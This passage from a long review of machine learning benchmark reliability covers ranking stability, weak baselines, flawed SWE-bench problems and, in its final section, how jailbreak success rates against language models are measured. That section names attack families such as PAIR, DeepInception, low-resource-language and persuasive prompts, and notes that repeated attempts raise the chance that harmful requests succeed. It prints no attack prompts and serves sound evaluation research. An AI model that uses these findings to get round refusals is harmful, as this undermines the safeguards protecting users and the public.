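Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both the Kaggle and ImageNot studies, built on these findings in a general defence of benchmarks, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, but argues that model rankings are their "primary scientific export". Rankings replicate surprisingly well, Hardt writes, while accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. On this view, the field does not need the scores themselves, so showing that a score is arbitrary does not undermine the case for benchmarks.

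Hardt does not extend the defence to current language models. Their developers train them on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before comparing them. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can change for irrelevant reasons.

Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weaker models then join the benchmark. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

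### Which tasks, and which winner?

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much model rankings depend on the choice of tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark that averages scores on eight language tasks. The study recomputed the ranking of about 55 models for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

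The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a swap between two almost equal models counts as a new result. Near-ties were likely, since many of the models were variants of one design, the transformer. Only six of the 55 models ever came first. A reader could trust SuperGLUE to identify a group of strong models, but should not put much weight on which of them ranked first.

Other benchmarks in the study were less stable. On the Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks. The study lists four selections that each leave out one task, and a different model won in two of them. On a set of 46 Atari games, the order of seven methods depended on whether they were ranked by mean or median score, since a few games with very high scores dominate the mean.

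Choosing between the mean and the median is purely a protocol choice, but changing the tasks also changes what the benchmark measures. A model that is better at one task may really be worse at another. Dehghani and colleagues therefore mainly show that "the best model" is often too broad a claim.

### Another person's summary

Automatic summarisation provides a cleaner test because researchers can keep the task fixed and change only the reference summaries, the human-written texts against which systems' summaries are compared. Most summarisation datasets have one reference per article. *References Matter* (2025) used SummEval, which has 11 for each of 100 news articles. The researchers picked one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation τ. If there are no ties, two rankings disagree on the order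 of a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs of systems.

| Metric | Average τ between rankings | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 31% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 25% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 19% |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 11% |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 7% |

The two metrics that compare meanings, BERTScore and BLEURT, gave more stable rankings than BLEU and ROUGE. Under ROUGE-1, the result of about a quarter of comparisons between two systems depended on whose summary the researchers used as the reference. ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that the study surveyed. Using more references makes rankings more stable, but when ROUGE takes the best match among them, it needs five to ten to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

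The same metrics were far more stable on DUC2004, an older collection of 489 articles with very short summaries. τ for ROUGE-1 was 0.99 among four language models on DUC2004, compared with about 0.6 for the same four on SummEval. The researchers suspect that the strict length limit is responsible. The wider gaps between the models' scores probably contribute too. Their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37 to 48 on DUC2004, but all four were within 2 points of each other on SummEval.

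A stable ranking can still be wrong. BLEURT had the most stable rankings on SummEval, but with a single reference, its scores for individual summaries usually matched human ratings less well than ROUGE scores did.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

If protocols mattered little, benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models similarly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning or refusal, and correlated the rankings after removing eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems.

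Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, even across concepts. A model that did well on knowledge tests usually did well on reasoning tests too. But safety benchmarks often ranked models differently, even within a single concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between rankings were near zero or negative.

Scoring format explained part of this. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted how well two tests agreed about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice refusal test produced a ranking closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests in which a language model judges free answers. In the equation above, these effects are interactions between model and format.

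The study does not show that the safety benchmarks are faulty. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as bias may have several parts that do not correlate, and two benchmarks can differ in much more than protocol. The capability benchmarks may also agree in large part because the models varied so much in size, with published figures from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Almost any sensible test would rank the largest of those models above the smallest.

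A small check within the study comes closer to isolating the effect of the protocol. For 14 benchmarks and three models, Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study that put solved examples in its prompts. The rank correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four, where software looked for an exact match in a free answer. These figures are rough, because with only three models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. They do fit the earlier evidence on answer extraction.

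### When to expect a reversal

Most of these results are consistent with each other once we account for the size of the gaps between methods. Suppose a new protocol changes one method's lead over another by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. A lead of 1 point then reverses 31% of the time, a lead of 4 points about 2% of the time, and a lead of 10 points almost never. The ImageNot designs spanned a decade of progress, whereas a typical new paper reports a small gain over last year's method. The order of landmark methods is therefore much more likely to survive a change of protocol than the order of neighbours on a leaderboard.

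A change of protocol tends to affect similar methods by similar amounts, so their ranking can survive even when the gap between them is small. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks they tested made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. People and networks differ more. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* scored both on the original and rebuilt test sets, accepting any reasonable label. Every network lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, while the accuracy of the five human labellers changed by no more than 1 point. Switching test sets could therefore easily reverse the ranking of a network and a person where it would not reverse the ranking of two networks. For the same reason, recommender systems that fail in different ways can change places under sampled ranking, and some attacks on language models can change places when the protocol changes.

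Tuning a method to a benchmark's protocol deliberately creates an interaction between the two. Suppose tuning adds 3 points that disappear under any other protocol. A tuned method that leads an untuned baseline by 2 points would then trail it by 1 point under another protocol. If both were tuned, the 3-point gains would cancel. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that many researchers tune on the test set because they assume the comparison is fair when everyone does so, and notes that no earlier study had isolated this case. The ImageNet results are encouraging, since later models had more opportunity to adapt to the test images but lost slightly less accuracy on the new ones. The assumption is weakest when a baseline is copied from an old paper, because it may have been tuned far less.

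### Passing a threshold

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't help when a decision depends on the score itself. Suppose a buyer accepts only classifiers with at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet. At least 30 of the models that Recht and colleagues tested would pass on the original test images. None would pass on the version matched to the original, although the models rank in almost the same order and both sets of labels are sound. Comparing two models cancels the protocol effect pⱼ, but comparing one model with a fixed number leaves all of it in.

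A developer that treats a model as safe below a certain score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is in the same position as the buyer. The developer could replace the fixed threshold with human experts' score on the same test, but that would remove only the part of the protocol effect that people and models share. On the rebuilt ImageNet, they shared very little of it.

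## Do reported gains hold up, and are faulty protocols dropped?

Every paper in a field can report a gain over its baseline while the field barely improves. Detecting this requires comparing old and new methods under one protocol, which researchers have done for search engines, image retrieval and small reasoning models. Many of the gains shrank or vanished, though inherited protocols explained only part of this.

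### Search results that did not add up

TREC, a long-running evaluation programme, supplies search researchers with shared collections of documents and queries. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) used these collections to check a decade of claims in *Improvements that don't add up*. A workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, reports that they found 108 papers at two leading conferences with scores on these collections. They recorded the score before and after each proposed improvement.

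Many papers reported statistically significant gains, but scores on the main search task showed no upward trend. Many results from 2008 were below the median of the systems that entered TREC a decade earlier. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier, released in 2005, scored 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than all but four of the results published since then. Scores did improve steadily on one specialised web search task.

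Weak baselines explain the paradox. Suppose an author raises a simple system's score from 0.18 to 0.21 and publishes. If the next author also starts from 0.18 and reaches 0.21 with a different method, both gains are real, but neither system is as good as Terrier.

The faulty convention was accepting a significant gain over any baseline as progress. The shared collections were not at fault, since they made the check possible. Search research was also too little standardised. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, made by cutting down or combining 11 originals. Lin (2018) contrasts this with language processing, where each paper repeats the earlier table of results and adds a row. Lin doubts that reviewers there would accept a hand-picked baseline.

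Lin also quotes the 2009 paper's conclusion that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved". *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) showed that this was too strong. The original graphs compared experiments that used short queries with TREC entries that used longer ones. When both used short queries, on every collection replotted some papers had beaten the best TREC score, and on two collections most had.

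Kharazmi and colleagues did, however, confirm the complaint about baselines. In seven papers from 2010 to 2012 on making search results more varied, 44% of the baselines were weak, 56% were middling and none were strong. They then applied nine such techniques to 71 existing systems. Even the most successful technique, which was given the official list of subtopics for each query, significantly improved 18 of 19 weak systems and 29 of 42 middling ones, but only 3 of 10 strong ones. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a technique would improve the best systems.

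### Thirteen years of metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a shop can find other photographs of the same product. Most papers propose a new loss function, the formula that penalises the network for misplacing images during training. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. Many later papers claimed to have more than doubled its accuracy.

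In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and image processing. They tuned every method with 50 rounds of automated search, without looking at the test images, and averaged the results of ten final runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Loss function | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
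|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On birds, the contrastive loss beat all 13 other methods. On cars and products, the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points, which is real progress but far less than a doubling. On cars, that gain meant about a fifth fewer errors.

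Much of the exaggeration came from copied baselines. Some of the low scores for the old losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only one pair for every two images in a training batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Most later authors cited these scores instead of running the old losses themselves. Lin presents this practice to search researchers as a good example. A shared results table stops authors from picking a convenient baseline, but it also preserves any mistakes it contains.

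Some comparisons were also unfair because the methods used different networks. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its rivals used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on birds, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Chance may also have contributed to the reported gains, since most papers gave no confidence intervals and often claimed improvements of only a few points.

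Under the inherited protocol, most papers had no separate validation data, so authors checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best figure. Untrained networks scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on one standard metric, normalised mutual information, on the products dataset because that dataset has about 20,000 classes. Musgrave and colleagues corrected all these problems together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They kept the field's usual division into training and test classes to make comparison with older papers easier.

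### Thirty questions

Developers often test reasoning models on AIME'24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics exam. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The models' answers are also partly random, so the same model can score differently each time.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. For one model, R1-Distill 1.5B, they report a standard deviation of 4.8 points in their later tests. With that much variation, two single runs of the same model would differ by at least three questions, or 10 points, about one time in five. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computer clusters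 moved its score by up to 8. The papers that introduced such models had used different temperatures and from 1 to 64 runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on the AIME exams and three on MATH-500. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | How its makers trained it further | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
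| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests vanished, but DeepScaleR's gain held up. So did the gains from supervised finetuning, which here means training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, more than doubled its starting score on both exams.

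The exam's small size is the inherited fault, and it makes chance a serious problem for anyone who runs the exam only once or twice. But chance between runs probably doesn't explain the Open-RS result. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, Open-RS averaged 32 runs, which would reduce that error to about a point. Different settings or a baseline score that was too low are more likely causes. Averaging runs can't remove the error that comes from which 30 questions happened to be on the exam.

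The study's conclusion that reinforcement learning had overfitted to the 2024 exam is less secure. It rests on weaker gains on the 2025 exam. FastCuRL's lead over its starting point shrank from 7.6 to 4.7 points, but that change is about as large as its standard error.

### Which faults can one author fix?

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers on evaluation across machine learning and sorted the failures into two groups. Failures of internal validity make a comparison on a single benchmark unreliable. They include weak baselines, unequal tuning, small test sets and overfitting from reusing a test set. Failures of external validity occur when progress on the benchmark does not carry over to the wider task, for instance because the metric rewards the wrong thing.

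Most of the faults in the three re-tests are internal, so a careful author can correct them without anyone else's agreement. External faults are harder to correct because, as Liao and colleagues observe, dataset builders lock in their design choices and all later work on the benchmark inherits the consequences.

Weak baselines turned up across many fields. In search, a 2004 method that used no neural network outperformed every neural method published up to 2019. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO, more because of refinements in its code than because of the new algorithm itself. In metric learning, Liao and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gains to better networks and unequal tuning. Reusing test sets did surprisingly little harm, as the Kaggle study also found. Because the review collected critiques, it is good evidence that the same faults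 recur, but it does not show what share of papers have them.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

Companies can abandon a benchmark faster than academic fields do. SWE-bench scores each software repair by running tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and in August 2024 released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score, and it urged other developers to stop too.

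OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, with at least six engineers examining each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of those it audited. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are likely to be more common among those a model keeps failing. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. If no model could legitimately solve those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

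The audit also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test material. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text, so rising scores could partly reflect memorization.

People outside OpenAI already knew that the benchmark was imperfect. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group, gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems had errors. It also says that developers had left out problems that would not run on their systems, so GPT-5's score covered 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it was still updating its own version in March 2026. A later section covers the use of a hard subset in safety testing.

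OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It screened all 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. In SWE-bench Verified, 16% of problems are known to be flawed, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI never audited 362 of the Verified problems and the Pro count includes tests that are too lenient. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, so the switch may still have helped.

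### Old complaints about new models

Even a successful correction may not reach the next group of researchers. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) argues that many current criticisms of language model testing repeat older ones. The review covers 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and identifies 22 recurring concerns. One of these, metric standardisation, includes the habit of using a metric despite its known weaknesses.

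Attention to these concerns rises and falls. Reproducibility appeared in 1.7% of the papers up to 2021 and in 15% of those from 2022 to 2024. Seven concerns, including the reliability of statistical tests, did not appear in the later period. The review shows the concerns are old, but it doesn't measure how often people who write new critiques know the earlier work. Its collection also ends in 2024, before many of the recent critiques it mentions.

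Conferences could preserve such lessons in the checklists authors complete when submitting papers. Dhar and colleagues found that the checklist for ACL, the main language-processing association, addresses 8 of the 22 concerns, and the one for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, addresses 6. Both cover statistical uncertainty, which would help with the 30-question exam, but neither has a specific item on experimental design, the category that includes unequal comparisons like those in metric learning.

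### Power and motive

OpenAI had both the power and a motive to drop SWE-bench Verified, though its decision did not bind anyone else. It had created the benchmark, and it uses coding scores in its own safety decisions, so a flawed test could mislead the company itself. Switching was also fairly easy for a developer that already runs its new models on many benchmarks. OpenAI may also have had a less flattering motive, since any leading developer might be glad to drop a test on which scores have almost stopped rising.

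In search research, those who wanted change had little power. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of scores so that authors and reviewers could check new results against the best earlier ones. They acknowledged that few new methods would look competitive in that comparison and that reviewers might reject papers about the rest. An author who adopts a strong baseline may lose the paper's main result, whereas the author in the example of the dozen baselines only had to do extra runs.

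Metric learning authors had the same disincentive. Musgrave and colleagues released their code, so later authors could run the old losses properly, but doing so would usually make a new method look less impressive. Reviewers could demand strong baselines from everyone at once, but most reviewers are authors themselves. Reiter (2026) complains in *I am worried by NLP research culture* that many researchers now care more about reaching a target number of papers than about findings. This is one senior researcher's opinion, but it fits the incentives.

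The remedy for reasoning tests is easier for an author to adopt alone, because ten runs of a small model on 30 questions take little compute and don't require changing the benchmark. Authors still have little motive to adopt it, since error bars can show that a reported gain may be noise.

Researchers change protocols quickly when the new one saves them work. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, examined 3,334 papers on text generation and called "metric inertia" a systemic problem. Yet in 2025 more papers used a language model as a judge than used human evaluation. In anomaly detection, adding a new metric beside point-adjusted F1 also took little work, and several authors did so.

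### Do readers discount the old results?

Nobody appears to have measured how often readers allow for a correction when they rely on an older result. Some corrections have reached readers. Kharazmi and colleagues credit the 2009 search study with prompting workshops and conference sessions on reproducibility, and a textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), reproduces Musgrave and colleagues' graph of claimed and actual progress. But a researcher who cites a loss function's published accuracy may never have seen that graph. A citation map like Greenberg's could show how many papers cite an old gain after it has been re-tested, and how many mention the re-test.

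Readers can also discount reported gains too much. Kharazmi and colleagues found authors citing the 2009 study as proof that search had not improved at all. Likewise, anyone who dismissed every published gain in small reasoning models would have been wrong about DeepScaleR and OpenThinker, though right about Open-RS.

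## Have tests of harmful-request refusal inherited arbitrary choices?

Tests of whether language models refuse harmful requests have inherited several choices, and one of them has seriously distorted results. These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attempt to get a forbidden answer worked. The judge can be a person, a simple text-matching rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer, or one kind of jailbreak more effective, than another.

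Three choices recur in this research: a list of requests called AdvBench, a rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and cut-offs that turn a judge's score into a yes or no.

### AdvBench and its 50-request subset

Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 with a paper on automated jailbreaks. Later papers mostly use its list of 520 harmful requests. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which gives the total as 521, Zou's team wrote 50 by hand and generated the rest from examples. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) counts more than 2,600 citations of the AdvBench paper, which is still a preprint.

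Requests generated from a few examples tend to resemble each other. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) count only 58 distinct behaviours in the list. A model that complies only with the bomb requests would therefore have a failure rate of 4.6% on the full list, but 1.7% if each behaviour counted once.

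Researchers usually deal with repeated requests by using a 50-request subset from a 2023 jailbreak paper led by Patrick Chao. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) say in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that they use it "to remove duplicate and near-duplicate requests". That is a good reason, and 50 is a sensible size because there are only 58 distinct behaviours to choose from.

The drawback is low precision. With 50 requests, each one changes the result by 2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 14 points if the true rate is 50%. Using all 520 requests would help less than it seems, because near-duplicates add little information. A larger set of distinct requests, such as Souly and colleagues' set of 313, would help more, reducing the margin to under 6 points.

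*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Mixtral 8x7B failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench requests even without a jailbreak. A high success rate on such a model is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak works.

The choice of request list can also change the refusal rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) applied the same jailbreaks to requests from two lists, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, using the same model and judge. For AdvBench, 42.8% of the answers were not refusals, compared with 58.1% for MaliciousInstruct. Adjusting for the mix of topics reduced the gap from 15.3 to 11.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

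### Anything but a refusal

Zou's team also popularised a simple scoring rule. Software searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I can't do that", and counts the attempt as a success if it finds none. Researchers usually choose this rule for practical reasons. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it inexpensive and fully reproducible, but a weak proxy for whether the model complied. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a list of 30 phrases for its main metric because the method is "deterministic, free, and instantaneous". It had about 215,000 answers to score.

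The rule also varies between papers. Mu describes a version that checks only how the answer begins, while the 30-phrase version searches the whole text and also rejects answers shorter than ten characters. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text the model may write can change the success rate under phrase matching by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not standardised this limit, so they consider those papers' success rates essentially incomparable.

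A more basic problem is that a model can fail to refuse and still give no help. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts on only 56.0% of the answers and wrongly counted 64.2% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. The best judge agreed on 90.7%. A third of the answers were to harmless questions, where phrase matching counts an ordinary helpful reply as a jailbreak. On a different sample, *JailbreakRadar* (2024) found that phrase matching was 75.63% accurate, so its accuracy depends heavily on which answers it scores.

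To test phrase matching, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average. The error also varied enough between jailbreaks to distort their ranking against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Phrase matching therefore tended to rank higher the jailbreaks that people rated lower.

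Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most often prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers, as well as GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. Phrase matching detects the missing refusal but not the drop in quality, so its error is largest for some of the jailbreaks it ranks highest.

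### Eight attacks and three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much judges can differ. They tested eight families of jailbreak on three fairly small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the 50 AdvBench requests on each model, for 150 cases per family.

They used three judges: phrase matching, a classifier that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had trained in 2023 on human preferences between pairs of answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B. Following Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions, Qwen3-30B checked whether an answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. The table shows four of the eight families.

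| Attack family | Phrase matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-language family had the most successes of any family under phrase matching (144 out of 150) but the fewest according to Qwen3-30B (4). Nguyen and colleagues examined the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal phrase.

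Persuasive prompts moved the other way, from seventh place to first. The phrase-matching and Qwen3-30B rankings correlate at about −0.46. With only eight families this could be chance, but it is close to what Souly and colleagues found with different jailbreaks and human ratings.

The figures from Qwen3-30B can't be taken as the true rates either, because nobody checked its judgments against human labels in this experiment, and it had also written the persuasive prompts whose results it judged. The judges also can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict, since the classifier found no successes for DeepInception where Qwen3-30B found 56. The 2.7% is still credible because the inspected answers show what went wrong.

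### Ninety attempts

A jailbreak's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets at each request. In the main experiment, DeepInception got one attempt per request, while a method called rewriting got up to 25, in five separate searches of up to five rounds each. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, the success rate was 64% for rewriting and 32% for DeepInception.

Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both methods at most five answers. DeepInception rose to 66%, while rewriting, which had led by 32 points, fell to 16% when limited to a single search. This doesn't establish which method is better, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its answers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

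Extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success, just as extra random alarms do in anomaly detection. For *K* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, that chance is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A method with *p* = 0.01 therefore has a success rate of 1% in a one-attempt test, but about 60% when *K* is 90.

If every request had the same 32% chance of succeeding on each attempt under DeepInception, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues observed 66%. Success rates usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than this calculation predicts, because real requests differ in difficulty.

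A judge's mistakes accumulate too. If a model never helps but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as successes, the reported rate after ninety independent answers per request would again be about 60%.

Another experiment shows both effects. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B the 50 requests with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, the rate was 0% under all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. Some of the answers counted as compliant were incoherent, but an informal manual check still put the rate at about 42%, so part of the increase was probably real. A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, so the number of attempts is relevant to safety.

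### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing rates meaningfully. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

The paper illustrates the first condition with an example from medicine. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, because the two numbers measure survival over different periods. A larger trial would not fix this.

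They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its method against 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 answers per request, while the 31% came from a single answer. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the first method on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 answers to each request under each setting. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose under settings that made the answers more varied. Much of the reported advantage therefore came from the number of attempts.

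The second condition can fail because some of the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that the developers' rules would not forbid under any reasonable reading, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so answering those two does not make a model unsafe.

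It can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For system A, it counts 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. B looks much less safe than A, although they are equally safe. Using the same judge for every system, even one that is equally accurate on each, is therefore not enough to make the rates comparable.

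These conditions apply to comparisons of rates. A tester who obtains one truly dangerous answer has found a weakness, whatever the overall rate.

### Cut-off scores and better judges

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers then have to choose a cut-off. Souly and colleagues' scoring instructions rate an answer's specificity *s* and convincingness *c* from 1 to 5. If *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

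(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

Souly and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 1. They designed it partly because a yes-or-no verdict hides how much help an answer gives, and they compare jailbreaks by their average scores. Nguyen and colleagues instead count any score above 0.5 as a success, and use the same cut-off for the classifier. They don't explain why they chose 0.5, though it is the obvious midpoint.

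An answer with two middling ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, 10 pass. If the cut-off were 0.25, 19 would pass. JADES, a newer judge with its own scoring scale, has a published yes-or-no cut-off of 0.25. It also has a three-category version with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75. The cut-off largely determines whether partial help counts as success, and there are reasonable arguments for and against counting it.

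The evidence that researchers inherit particular cut-offs is weaker than the evidence that they inherit AdvBench or phrase matching. Published cut-offs differ, and many people would pick 0.5 independently. The habit of reducing a graded score to a yes or no seems more widespread than any one cut-off.

In September 2026, Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Mu used the same language model for the five judges that need one, and the published cut-offs for those that produce scores. JADES came first on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%, followed by StrongREJECT, the judge from Souly and colleagues, with 89.5% and 93.0%. Both break the decision into parts, and both did better than the judges that ask a model for one overall verdict.

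Each set came from the makers of one of the six judges, whose idea of success may favour their own judge. JADES also ranked first on the set its makers did not create, which makes its lead more convincing. Both sets are in English and contain only a few hundred answers.

Accuracy alone can be misleading when most answers are failures. In Mu's second set, people labelled only 73 of 330 answers as successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, close to the human rate of 22%. The errors may not cancel for another model or jailbreak.

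A single judge's accuracy also varies between samples. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers in Mu's first set, 82.0% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) and 78.3% in Chao and colleagues' test. Even if a judge did well in the paper that introduced it, it still needs checking on new kinds of answers.

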